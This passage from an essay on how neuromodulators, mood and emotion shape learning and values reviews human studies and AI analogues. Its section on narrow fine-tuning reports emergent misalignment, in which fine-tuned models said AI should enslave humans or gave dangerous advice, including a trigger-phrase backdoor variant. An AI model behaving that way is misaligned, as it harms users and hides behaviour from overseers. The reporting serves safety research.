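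They propose that frontal regions which monitor benefits and drawbacks control the switch between the phasic and tonic modes. When a task keeps yielding rewards, the phasic mode helps the animal exploit it. When the rewards decline and stay low, the tonic mode leads the animal to disengage and explore alternatives. In *Pharmacological and pupillary evidence for the noradrenergic contribution to reinforcement learning*, a single dose of atomoxetine, which raises noradrenaline, made people with Parkinson's disease choose more consistently with their value estimates. The task was fairly stable, so sticking with the best option was the right strategy.

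If moral commitments work like tasks, a long period of low reward should weaken them. Yet some people care for a sick parent through months of exhaustion and little thanks, when the theory predicts they would look for something else to do. The care may itself be rewarding to them, but then the theory has to explain where that reward comes from, and noradrenaline does not explain it.

### Pupils and beta blockers

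The pupil widens when the locus coeruleus is active, so researchers use pupil size as a rough indicator of noradrenaline. In *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization*, Li, Marble and colleagues (2026) recorded pupil size and electrical brain activity in about 60 people as they predicted which color would appear next. In one block of 120 trials, the typical color sometimes jumped to a new one and stayed there. In the other, an odd color sometimes appeared once before the old pattern resumed. The instructions explained which kind of block it was.

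Surprising colors widened the pupils in both blocks. When changes lasted, a stronger pupil response went with a larger revision of the next prediction, but when surprises were one-offs, it went with a smaller revision. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that noradrenaline simply increases learning. Li and colleagues suggest that it marks the boundary between one situation and another, so that the brain links what it learns to the right situation. After an odd color, the pupils widened a second time around the next prediction, which may reflect a return to the old situation. A person who could do this with moral experience might treat a brutal month in an army camp as a separate situation and come home with her old priorities. But pupils are an indirect measure of noradrenaline, and a correlation can't show that noradrenaline caused the difference in learning.

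*The Computational, Pharmacological, and Physiological Determinants of Sensory Learning under Uncertainty* (Lawson, Bisby and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that tested noradrenaline's causal role. Forty volunteers took either a placebo or propranolol, a beta blocker that stops noradrenaline from acting on one family of receptors. They heard a high or low tone, then said whether a picture, sometimes blurred by visual noise, showed a face or a house. The tones predicted the pictures, but the relationship changed over time. People on propranolol were slower to update their beliefs about this relationship and relied more on their expectations when the picture was noisy. Their reactions were no slower on average, so drowsiness doesn't explain the result. In the placebo group, pupil size tracked surprises about the relationship, and propranolol weakened this link.

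These results fit Yu and Dayan's theory, but the evidence is thin. The difference in learning rate only just reached statistical significance, and the drug's effect on people's beliefs about how changeable the task was did not. *Pharmacological Fingerprints of Contextual Uncertainty*, the larger study mentioned in the first section, blocked a different noradrenaline receptor. Blocking it did not change how fast people learned the current pattern, and the effect on those beliefs did not survive correction for the number of drugs tested. The same study gives firmer support to the acetylcholine half of the theory. Blocking acetylcholine slowed learning and made people's beliefs about how changeable the task was more erratic, as expected if they mistook chance events for real changes.

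Noradrenaline may also affect how far a lesson spreads. In *Noradrenaline causes a spread of association in the hippocampal cognitive map*, volunteers took either atomoxetine, which raises noradrenaline, or a placebo, and then learned pairs of birds. Bird 2 appeared with bird 1 in one room and with bird 3 in another, and the pairs together formed a hidden ring. The paper reports that raising noradrenaline made associations spread beyond the pairs people had learned. The experiment didn't test attitudes, but if the same happens with moral lessons, something a person learns while highly aroused could alter her attitudes on loosely related matters.

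### Controlling where an artificial network learns

Engineers can build a simple version of this control with the three-factor rule from the first section, in which a modulating signal, M, multiplies the effect of two units' joint activity. If each joint activation strengthens a connection by 0.1 when M is 1, ten activations strengthen it by 1.0. When M is 0.02, the same ten activations strengthen it by only 0.02. M can also differ between parts of the network, so that one part learns while another keeps its existing connection strengths.

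In 2017, Roby Velez and Jeff Clune used this idea to prevent catastrophic forgetting in a very small network that controlled a simulated forager. The forager had to learn which foods were nutritious and which were poisonous in alternating summers and winters. A simulated chemical spread from one point in the network during summer and from another during winter, and connections learned only where it was present. The network stored what it learned in each season in a separate part, and the forgetting disappeared. But the researchers tied each release point to a season, so the network never had to detect that the world had changed, which is the problem Yu and Dayan's theory addresses.

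Thomas Miconi and colleagues went a step further in 2019 by letting the network produce its own modulating signal. Training shaped both when the network released the signal and what its connections stored. They tested these networks on learning which of several cues predicted a reward, finding a reward hidden in a maze, and predicting the next word in a text. Modulated networks did better than networks with unmodulated plasticity on the first two tasks, and slightly better than a standard network at predicting words.

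ANML, which Shawn Beaulieu and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses two networks. One learns to classify images, and the other raises or lowers activity in parts of the first depending on the image. Because connections to silent units hardly change, controlling activity also controls learning. The researchers prepared both networks by meta-learning, which improves a system's starting weights over many rounds of learning sequences of tasks. ANML could then learn 600 kinds of handwritten character one after another, in more than 9,000 updates, and remembered far more of them than earlier methods.

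Interest has revived because developers want language models that keep learning after release. Zador and colleagues point out that a medical imaging system trained at one hospital performs worse at another with different scanners and patients, and can't correct itself. They list neuromodulatory control among the principles that might help. The recent proposals are more ambitious than the older systems, but their evidence is weaker. In *Neuro-Vesicles*, Li, Xu and Kane (2025) set out the mathematics of small packets that a network releases in response to its own activity or errors. The packets move between parts of the network, may attach to one and alter its activity, weights or learning rule, and then expire.

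In a September 2026 position paper, Li and colleagues call neurotransmitters a missing dimension of artificial networks. They propose signals that depend on the network's current state and adjust the importance of each task, the learning rate, which pathways can learn, and the stability of individual weights. They report no experiments and leave open how many signals a network would need and what should trigger them.

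One of its formulas shows how much the details matter. To keep a weight stable, a signal has to shrink the change to that weight:

new weight = old weight − signal × change

The paper's formula for stabilizing single weights multiplies the whole result instead:

new weight = signal × (old weight − change)

If the old weight is 2, the proposed change is 0.5 and the signal is 0.1, the first formula gives 1.95 and the second gives 0.15, nearly erasing the weight. Selective forgetting is one of the paper's aims, but a designer who wanted to protect a model's values would need the first formula.

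Some commercial systems already advertise neuromodulation. *ZenBrain* (Bering, 2026) describes a memory system for AI agents that includes a "neuromodulator engine". Bering evaluated a simplified scoring component rather than the full system. It correctly answered 47.7 percent of 500 questions about long chat histories, about the same as the rival systems Letta (48.4 percent) and Mem0 (47.2 percent). He tested the neuromodulator part only in a simulation, with a stand-in for the real code, so the results are little evidence of whether it helps.

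These experiments tested foraging, mazes, word prediction, handwriting and memory for facts, not values. A network's values depend on its weights just as its skills do, so a method that protects skills might also protect values. But skills can often occupy separate parts of a network, as the summer and winter lessons did, while honesty has to apply in every situation. Other methods also reduce forgetting without imitating neuromodulators, such as replay, which mixes old examples in with new ones. To show that networks need something like noradrenaline, a method that imitates it would have to protect values better than these other methods do.

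### When a narrow lesson spreads

A language model's weights do not change while it is in use, so new experience cannot overwrite its values. Fine-tuning does change the weights, and the standard method has no way to distinguish a lesson about one task from a reason to revise everything. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues showed that training on a narrow task can affect a model's behavior far beyond that task. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied insecure code without disclosing the flaws. The examples did not mention ethics or politics.

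Betley and colleagues then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving a bored user dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. They called the effect emergent misalignment. It fits the definition of value drift used here, because the training was aimed at one narrow behavior and unintentionally changed others.

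Two variations suggest the model learned more than a coding habit. When the users in the examples said they needed insecure code for a security class, training on the same kind of code produced no broad misalignment. This resembles the reward-training result in the section on dopamine, where describing cheating as acceptable prevented most of the other misbehavior. In the other variation, the assistant wrote insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. The trained model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and almost never without it. A network can evidently limit what it learns to one context if the training data mark that context clearly. Li, Marble and colleagues think arousal signals help people draw such boundaries for themselves.

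Fine-tuning on bad advice can have the same effect as fine-tuning on bad code. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports, and the models gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights, which is tiny by current standards.

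A slower or better-timed learning rate does not seem to be enough to prevent emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning task. They found no strong run that learned the task as well as the others while staying better aligned. The damage varied across questions, and the activity a question produced in the model before fine-tuning helped predict how well aligned the answer would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions for the training prompts and for unrelated questions, which would explain why the misalignment spread. An artificial neuromodulator that only raised or lowered learning across the whole network would probably do no better than these schedules. To improve on them, it would have to act selectively on the activity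 that the narrow task shares with unrelated questions.

Even a selective signal might not help if surprise controlled it. The first few examples of sabotaged code would be surprising, and a system like Yu and Dayan's might treat them as exceptions. By the hundredth, it should infer that its environment had changed and start learning faster. So this kind of control would at most protect a model from a few corrupted examples in an otherwise good data set, not from thousands of consistently bad ones. To test whether it protects against a few, researchers could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same mixture of good and corrupted examples, only one of them with the modulating signal, and compare their answers to questions about honesty and harm.

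Emergent misalignment has been easy to reverse in the cases researchers have tried. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that about 120 examples of good behavior were enough to restore a model fine-tuned on insecure code to normal. This suggests that the fine-tuning had not erased the model's earlier values, but had made a different pattern of behavior dominant over them. People seem to recover more slowly. Half of the Parkinson's patients who stopped taking dopamine agonists still had an impulse control disorder a year later, although a compulsion is very different from a bad answer to a question. A model that 120 examples can repair may also need very few examples to go wrong again.

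### When post-training sets a model's values

If fine-tuning can move values so easily, the order of the training stages should matter. In 2025, Mehar Bhatia and colleagues studied this by testing Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of several sizes at intervals during post-training. They asked the models value-laden questions, recorded whether each answer supported, opposed or was neutral toward a position, and tracked how the proportions changed.

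Most of the change in the models' stances came in the supervised stage, when the models learned to imitate example answers. The next stage, preference optimization, trains a model to favor the better of two answers, and many developers rely on it to instill good values. In these experiments it rarely changed the stances that the supervised stage had set. The main reason seems to be that the better and worse answers in widely used preference data sets usually express much the same values and differ in other ways, such as clarity or tone. When the researchers built pairs of answers that differed in their values, preference optimization shifted the models' stances by amounts that depended on the algorithm.

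A stance on a contested question is narrower than a value, and a model may change its position on immigration without becoming less honest. The timing is still informative. The effects of the early stage last because later training seldom pushes against them, not because the network has become less plastic, as the ease of emergent misalignment shows. Many preference methods also penalize the model for moving far from its starting point, which slows every change, good or bad. A developer who wants a model to put honesty first therefore has to choose the supervised examples with that in mind, or build preference data in which the worse answer is dishonest and not just badly written.

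## Mood and how it changes what rewards are worth

Noradrenaline and acetylcholine may affect how much a person learns from an outcome, while mood may affect how good the outcome seems to her. Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, argue that this effect of mood is useful. In their theory, mood sums up recent reward prediction errors, so it reflects whether life has lately been better or worse than expected. It then makes new rewards seem better or worse than they are. If they are right, a run of luck could change what someone pursues without changing her priorities.

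### Better than expected

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 people choose 150 times between a certain sum of money and a gamble. After every two or three choices, participants rated how happy they were from 0 to 100. Their money grew from £20 to £28.51 on average, but their happiness did not rise, averaging 60 at the start and 54 at the end. Recent events explained the ratings better than total earnings did:

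happiness = baseline + w₁ × (certain rewards) + w₂ × (expected winnings) + w₃ × (prediction errors)

Each term in brackets is a running total that gives less weight to older events. On average, an event kept 61 percent of its weight from one trial to the next, so winning £1 five trials ago mattered 8 percent as much as winning £1 just now. Prediction errors had more weight than expected winnings (w₃ is larger than w₂). In a coin flip between £2 and nothing, the expected winnings are £1, and the prediction error is +£1 after a win and −£1 after a loss. Getting nothing therefore lowers the player's happiness, although she is no poorer than before.

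The model also fit the ratings of 18,420 people who played a 30-trial version on their phones, unpaid and for points. When Rutledge and colleagues split these players into 92 groups of 200, all three weights were positive in every group. Results were much the same in another laboratory group who could see their total earnings whenever they rated their happiness, so people were probably not just reporting how much they thought they had won. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, lists one preregistered replication, from 2021, which mostly confirmed the findings. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* concludes that happiness follows the errors people can learn from, whatever the size of the reward.

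The evidence that dopamine produces these feelings is less direct. Activity in the lower part of the striatum, which receives dopamine, followed the same quantities as happiness, but a brain scan can't show which chemical was responsible. Eldar and colleagues cite an experiment in which raising dopamine increased the happiness that some kinds of reward brought. They say it is still an open question how the brain represents mood, and that dopamine and serotonin are both candidates.

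### When mood speeds up learning

Suppose a wet spring brings more fruit to every tree in a valley. An animal that learns about each tree separately will be pleasantly surprised at each one. It would do better to conclude that fruit is more plentiful everywhere. In Eldar and colleagues' theory, mood approximates this conclusion with little computation. Each surprise improves the animal's mood, which makes the next fruit seem larger, so the animal's expectations rise faster.

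Two equations describe the process, one for mood (m) and one for the estimated reward (V):

new m = m + η × [(r − V) − m]

new V = V + α × (r + f × m − V)

Here r is the actual reward, α is the learning rate, and η sets how quickly mood responds to surprises. The mood bias, f, sets how much mood adds to the animal's experienced reward. When f is 0, mood has no effect on learning.

An animal that starts out expecting nothing receives a reward of 10 each time, with α = 0.2, η = 0.5 and f = 1.2. The first reward raises its estimate to 2 and its mood to 5. The second feels like 10 + 1.2 × 5 = 16, so the estimate rises to 4.8, compared with 3.6 without the bias. The table shows the estimate after more rewards. The last column differs only in that mood responds to surprises as the animal feels them, not as they really are.

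| Rewards so far | No mood bias | Mood follows actual surprises | Mood follows felt surprises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 11.6 |
| 8 | 8.3 | 10.8 | 21.0 |
| 18 | 9.8 | 10.0 | −1.0 |

When mood follows actual surprises, the estimate reaches 9.3 after four rewards instead of the twelve it takes without the bias. It overshoots slightly and then settles at the right level. When mood follows felt surprises, a good mood makes the reward feel larger, which improves mood further, until the animal expects 21 from something worth 10. The reward then falls short of expectations, mood drops, and the process runs in reverse. This cycle repeats about every 20 rewards and never settles. With a bias below 1.2, the swings would gradually die away.

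Learning normally brings mood back to its baseline, because a reward stops being surprising once expectations catch up. Eldar and colleagues use this to explain why people's happiness eventually returns to its usual level, even after winning the lottery. Mood therefore regulates itself as long as learning works and mood does not bias the perceived value of rewards too strongly.

### A seven-dollar spin

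The assumption in the last column comes from Eldar and Niv's *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability* (2015). In their model, mood multiplies rewards and stays within limits, but similar endless swings occur when the bias is strong. Eldar and Niv tested the idea on 56 people who played slot machines that paid 25 cents with different probabilities. After the first game, participants spun a wheel of fortune, rigged so that half won $7 and half lost $7. They then played two more games with new machines. In a final test, they chose between machines from different games, without seeing the results.

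Winning or losing the spin changed how people felt in the next game, though by the third game the difference was no longer statistically significant. The spin also affected later preferences, but only in people who scored high on a questionnaire about unstable mood. Among them, winners preferred machines from just after the spin and losers preferred machines from before it, although the machines paid out equally often. Participants' estimates of how often each machine paid did not depend on the spin, so the mood seems to have changed how much a win was worth to them without changing their beliefs about the odds. The effect on preferences only just reached statistical significance, but it appeared in two separate groups.

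Emotionally stable people showed no sign of mood bias, which is odd if the bias exists because it helps everyone learn. Other results suggest its effect is small or unreliable in most people. In *What is in the feedback?*, people whom researchers had made sad learned as well as others. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* found that people reacted less to losses on happier days in one learning task, but found no such relationship in another.

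Serotonin may affect how strongly mood biases the value people place on rewards. In *A mechanistic account of serotonin’s impact on mood*, each participant won £7 to £9 on a wheel of fortune on one day and lost a similar amount on another. Taking an SSRI made positive mood influence what participants learned. The drug may therefore work partly by changing how a good mood affects learning, as well as by improving mood directly.

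This bias matters most to the momentum theory, but is hard to measure in one person. Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, tested 163 healthy people twice, two weeks apart. A person's baseline mood and the effect of feedback on it were reasonably stable. But when the researchers simulated people with a known mood bias and a realistic amount of noise, their estimates of the bias correlated with the true values at less than 0.40. Eldar and Niv estimated the bias from choices instead of mood ratings, so this problem may not affect their results in the same way.

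### Good moods and risky choices

Mood can also affect decisions that involve no learning. In *Neuro-computational account of how mood fluctuations arise and affect decision making*, Vinckier, Rigoux and colleagues (2018) gave 61 people across three experiments a general-knowledge quiz, manipulating its difficulty and feedback to create runs of success and failure. Between questions, participants chose whether to accept a challenge that required squeezing a handgrip with just the right force. They could win between €1 and €5 if they succeeded and lose a sum in the same range if they failed. They knew the quiz had no bearing on the challenge.

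The choices fitted this formula, where p is the chance of success:

appeal of accepting = k(gain) × p × gain − k(loss) × (1 − p) × loss

The two k's are the weights a person gives to gains and losses. If both weights are 1, a gamble with an even chance of winning or losing €4 has an appeal of zero. If a good mood changed the weights to 1.2 and 0.9, the appeal would be +0.6, and if a bad mood swapped them, it would be −0.6. These weights are invented, but the direction of the changes fits the brain-imaging results. As the estimated mood improved, activity rose in part of the prefrontal cortex that responds to rewards, and potential gains counted for more. As mood worsened, activity rose in the anterior insula, which responds to pain and other unpleasant events, and potential losses counted for more.

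The quiz changed participants' moods but not their confidence that they would succeed at the next challenge, so they don't seem to have taken more risks simply because they felt more skillful. However, only 23 people rated their moods, and Vinckier and colleagues had to use the quiz results to infer the moods of the people they scanned.

This is a change in weight, like the effect of citalopram on the price of a shock. A person wants money and dislikes losing it in either mood, but takes a different gamble. The experiment did not involve anyone else's welfare, so it can't show whether mood also changes how much weight people give to harm to others.

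### Depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder

Eldar and colleagues suggest that depression could arise when a person learns too little from bad outcomes. Like the gambler on a dopamine agonist, she would come to expect too much, but in her case repeated disappointment would keep her mood low.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, found evidence of a different problem. In five experiments with 2,043 people, most participants played a gambling game like Rutledge's, filled in questionnaires on depression and anxiety, or did both. Depression and anxiety often occur together, so the researchers separated the traits specific to each from the general distress they share. People with more depression-specific traits had a weaker mood response to prediction errors, as did patients with mood disorders. Among people who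 were not patients, those with more anxiety-specific traits had a stronger response. People with more general distress had a lower baseline mood and were more reluctant to take risks.

These associations were weak (the correlation for anxiety was probably between 0.02 and 0.14), but they suggest that depression is partly a loss of responsiveness, in which good news improves a person's mood less than it should. A steady mood can therefore be a sign of poor regulation, just as large swings can.

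Bipolar disorder, in which people have episodes of mania and usually also of depression, is the more natural example of mood reinforcing itself. In *Misperceiving Momentum*, Moningka and Mason (2024) had 21 people with the disorder, none in a major episode at the time, and 21 others bet on a roulette wheel. In the patients, activity in the striatum followed prediction errors distorted by recent luck, as the theory predicts. This effect was not significant in the comparison group. However, the difference between the groups was not significant either, and most of the patients were taking medication, so the result is suggestive at best.

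During a mood episode, people's choices can differ greatly from their usual ones. Vinckier and colleagues note that depressed patients tend to neglect the positive side of a choice and manic patients its possible bad consequences. Moningka and Mason describe research in which people with bipolar disorder react to success with bursts of confidence or pursue a goal to excess. A woman who has always put her family first might, while manic, invest their savings in a doomed business because she is certain it will make them rich. Her estimate of the reward would be badly wrong, but her family might still be her first priority. When depressed, she might stop visiting her children because she expects that neither she nor they would enjoy it.

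Whether she is ashamed afterwards is better evidence about her priorities than what she did, as with the Parkinson's patients who gambled. But recovery is often incomplete. Moningka and Mason report that unstable mood persists between episodes and predicts new ones. Their own patients had been out of an episode for at least two months but still had more symptoms than the comparison group and scored higher on a measure of impulsivity (77 against 63). None of these studies gave patients a values questionnaire both during an episode and afterwards, which would most directly test whether priorities return along with mood.

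### Does disgust make people harsher?

A passing feeling might also affect moral judgment directly. Psychologists have tested this most often with disgust, a brief emotion rather than a mood, because people can feel it when nobody has done anything wrong. In a typical experiment, participants judge someone's misconduct while sitting at a filthy desk or after drinking something bitter. If they condemn it more harshly than participants who weren't disgusted, an irrelevant feeling has affected their judgment.

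Early experiments often found that disgust from an unrelated source made moral judgments harsher, and some researchers took this as strong evidence that feelings drive moral judgment. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, pooled 50 studies, 19 of them unpublished. Disgust made judgments harsher by 0.11 standard deviations on average, which explains only about 0.3 percent of the variation in people's judgments. The average was 0.17 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones. This gap suggests publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish positive results and leave others unpublished. When Landy and Goodwin estimated what the published average would have been without this bias, they got −0.01, which is essentially no effect.

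Even the 0.11 estimate may be too high, because a participant seated at a filthy desk may be annoyed with the researcher, and that annoyance could make her judge others more harshly. Disgusting tastes and smells had larger effects than pictures, and imagining something disgusting had almost none. This could mean that only strong, physical disgust matters, but few studies used tastes or smells.

A later test, *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments*, supports the skeptical reading. In two large samples totaling 1,412 people, disgust did not directly make judgments more severe. The effect also did not depend on how sensitive people were to their own bodily states, although some earlier work had suggested it did. *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (2025) still calls the wider debate unresolved, partly because researchers disagree about whether "moral disgust" is real disgust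 or a figure of speech.

A lasting tendency to feel disgust evidently has a closer connection to moral judgment than a feeling of disgust that lasts a few minutes. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023) pooled data from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between how easily people are disgusted and how harshly they judge wrongdoing. This doesn't show that disgust causes the harshness. As Landy and Goodwin point out, strict people may notice more of other people's bad hygiene, and conservative views are associated with both proneness to disgust and harsh judgment.

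Other feelings, such as anger, may have more influence than disgust, but these results contrast with the serotonin experiments, where citalopram changed moral choices with little or no effect on mood. A neuromodulator may be able to change how much weight a person gives a moral concern without changing how she feels, and a strong feeling may barely change her moral judgment.

### OpenAI models in the same game

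In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Rutledge's gambling task to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Each model played 30 text-based sessions of 90 choices, starting with 500 points, and rated its happiness every two or three choices. The researchers compared the results with those of 747 people who had played the game in the research on depression and anxiety.

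The happiness equation described the models' ratings well. Prediction errors affected the models about as much as they affected people, but all four models had a higher baseline. In the newer models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, earlier outcomes influenced the ratings for longer than they did in people, so their "mood" was more persistent, at least in what they wrote.

Their choices also varied by model. GPT-4.1 gambled about as often as people did, but apparently for different reasons. GPT-3.5 weighted losses 2.72 times as heavily as gains, and people also usually give losses more weight. GPT-4.1 weighted losses only 0.57 times as heavily as gains. A coin flip that wins 40 points or loses 60 has an average loss of 10 points. If loss weighting were the only attitude to risk involved, the flip would be worth about −62 points under GPT-3.5's weighting and about +3 under GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1's choices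 were also more consistent than people's.

All four models are now old, and they come from one company, so the trend may not have continued. The happiness ratings are also weak evidence of anything like a mood. The model had the results of earlier gambles in its context, so it could produce a plausible rating from those results without having a mood. A later section examines whether a language model has a persistent internal emotional state.

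The study also tested only half of the momentum theory. It measured how outcomes affected the ratings, but its analysis of choices left mood out. To test whether a model's "mood" affects its choices, researchers could repeat the wheel-of-fortune experiment, giving the model a large unexpected win between two games and then asking it to choose between equally good options from each. Engineers can also build a mood into an artificial agent, as the next section describes.

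### What outlasts a mood

In Eldar and Niv's experiment, the wheel still affected which machines people preferred after its effect on their feelings had mostly faded. *Value-based decision-making between affective and non-affective memories* found differences in preference 24 and 48 hours after a similar spin, although the spin had not changed how well people learned at the time. A mood can therefore leave behind a distorted estimate of what a reward is worth. A language model normally starts its next conversation without any such trace.

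In people, further experience should usually correct the mistake, as it did for the man whose colleagues had put him off his friends. Mistakes made in a bad mood can last longer, because the mood may keep a person away from what she now undervalues.

There is good evidence that mood can change estimates of reward for minutes or days, at least in some people, and reasonable evidence that it changes how much possible gains and losses count in a risky choice. A change in estimated reward doesn't amount to a change in values, and direct evidence on lasting values is almost entirely missing. The long panel studies offer indirect evidence, because the order of participants' priorities changed only slowly even though they must have been through many good and bad moods over the years. Ordinary moods probably leave values mostly unchanged. A depression that lasts for years may be different, since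 it can keep a person away from friends, work and causes for so long that she builds a life without them, and her priorities may then adapt to that life.

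## Emotion as a guide to choice, in patients and in artificial agents

A mood can make everything seem better or worse, but an emotion can attach to a single option, as when someone feels a knot in her stomach at the thought of signing a particular contract. The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued that people need such reactions to choose well. His main evidence came from patients with brain damage who could still reason about what to do but made disastrous decisions. If he was right, an artificial agent without emotions might also describe the right choice but fail to make it.

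### Patients who know better

Damasio's patients had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. One of them, E.V.R., appears in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994). His memory was intact, and he got a perfect score on a card-sorting test that requires people to notice when a rule has changed. When researchers described social problems and ethical dilemmas to him, he solved them about as well as anyone. In his own life, though, he often made decisions that went against his interests and didn't learn from the results.

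*The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) reports that many such patients had been successful before the damage. Afterwards they struggled to plan a working day or choose suitable friends, and they made decisions that lost them money and social standing. They seem to have kept their knowledge of what is right and prudent but stopped acting on it. Neither paper reports a values questionnaire, so the patients' priorities may have changed as well.

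Damasio noticed that these patients also showed little emotion in situations where most people would. His somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily) connects the two problems. Suppose a man once lent money to a charming acquaintance and lost it. His ventromedial cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and the distress he felt. When another charming acquaintance asks for a loan, the link reactivates part of the distress, either in the body or in the brain areas that represent it. This reaction marks lending as a bad option, perhaps before he is aware of it, and he can refuse without working through every possible outcome. Without such markers, Damasio argues, all the options look about equally good, and deciding becomes slow and error-prone.

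He and his colleagues tested part of this by measuring skin conductance, which rises when something emotional makes a person sweat slightly. The patients responded normally to loud noises but did not respond to disturbing pictures, such as scenes of mutilation. Healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere in the brain did respond to the pictures.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

Ordinary tests didn't detect the patients' difficulty, so Bechara and colleagues designed a card game that did. Players start with a loan of $2,000 in play money and turn over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. Players don't know how the decks differ or when the game will end.

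The totals below follow from the card-by-card payoffs in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*.

| Deck | Pay per card | Penalties in the first ten cards | Total after eight cards | Total after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | +$150 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | +$800 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$400 | +$250 |

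The 44 healthy players tried all the decks and favored A and B at first, but gradually moved to C and D. E.V.R. and a few patients with similar damage kept going back to A and B. Nine patients with damage elsewhere in the brain played like healthy people, so brain damage in general doesn't explain the difference. E.V.R. did no better when he played again a month later, the day after that, and six months later, whereas healthy players improved with practice.

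After a large penalty, the patients avoided that deck for a while, as healthy players did, but they returned to it sooner. In another version of the game, the penalties came immediately and the rewards later, and the patients again chose according to the immediate outcome. Bechara and colleagues therefore concluded that the patients were insensitive to future consequences, rather than too fond of reward or insensitive to punishment.

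*Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996) measured skin conductance during the game in seven patients and 12 other people. Damasio reports that healthy players began to sweat in the few seconds before they chose from a bad deck, and that this response grew as the game went on. The patients responded normally after losing money but never developed the anticipatory response, which looks very much like a missing marker.

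### What the players knew

In 1997, Damasio's group claimed that healthy players start favoring the good decks before they know which decks are good. Their evidence came from interrupting the game to ask players open questions, such as what they knew about what was going on.

People often know more than they volunteer in answer to a vague question. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, repeated the original procedure with 20 students and gave 20 others a detailed questionnaire. The second group rated each deck and estimated its average result after the first 20 cards and after every ten from then on. At every check, most of them could identify one of the decks that had given them the best results so far. Nearly everyone who chose well could also report figures that would justify the choice. Their answers were more reliable than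 their choices, so unconscious bodily signals aren't needed to explain why healthy people learn the game.

In their reply, *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) point out that the hypothesis concerns whether an emotional signal is present, not whether the player is aware of the facts. Several of their patients kept choosing the bad decks after working out which ones were bad, so knowledge alone was evidently not enough to make them choose well.

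Maia and McClelland (2005) offer another explanation, that the patients have trouble with reversal learning, the ability to change a response when it is no longer rewarded. After eight cards, deck B is $800 ahead, so a player has to unlearn an early preference for it. They cite an experiment by Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah, who reshuffled the cards to remove the early advantage of the bad decks. Patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy people, although they should still have lacked somatic markers. Maia and McClelland add that the ventromedial cortex connects directly to the striatum, where it could influence choice without feedback from the body. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, also rejects the idea that decisions normally depend on such feedback.

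The reshuffled game is the hardest result for Damasio to explain, and the role of bodily signals remains unproven. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* notes that his supporters also draw on brain imaging and drug studies. Both sides accept that a patient can know which decks are bad and keep choosing them. But if the reversal account is right, E.V.R. held on to an early preference for too long, which is a failure to adapt rather than a form of drift.

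### Harm, fairness and intention

The same patients answer most moral questions normally, including questions about cheating on taxes. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, their answers differ from other people's when a dilemma involves seriously injuring someone with their own hands, as in the footbridge case. In these dilemmas, patients are more likely than other people to approve of killing one person to save several, and they decide faster. They also judge acts mainly by their results. They may think a woman who tried to poison a colleague and failed did little wrong, because nobody was hurt.

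Weaker emotion is a plausible cause. In healthy people, a stronger skin response to such a dilemma goes with less willingness to approve of the harm, and *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that the patients show no such response before they approve it. Damage to the hippocampus has the opposite effect. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found that patients with this damage rejected harm to even one person more often than healthy people did, and had stronger skin responses.

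Patients with ventromedial damage reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game more often than other people, even though this costs them money, so the damage doesn't simply make people cold and calculating. *The role of social cognition in decision making* argues that a general loss of emotion can't explain both this result and the patients' choices in moral dilemmas, and notes that the game involves real money while the dilemmas are hypothetical. Patients may be less distressed than other people by an imagined killing but angrier about a real unfair offer.

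In the serotonin experiments, citalopram had the opposite effect to ventromedial damage on both kinds of choice, so serotonin may affect moral choices partly through the ventromedial cortex. But this is only a resemblance between separate experiments, and no patients with the damage received the drug in them.

### Early damage, psychopathy and dementia

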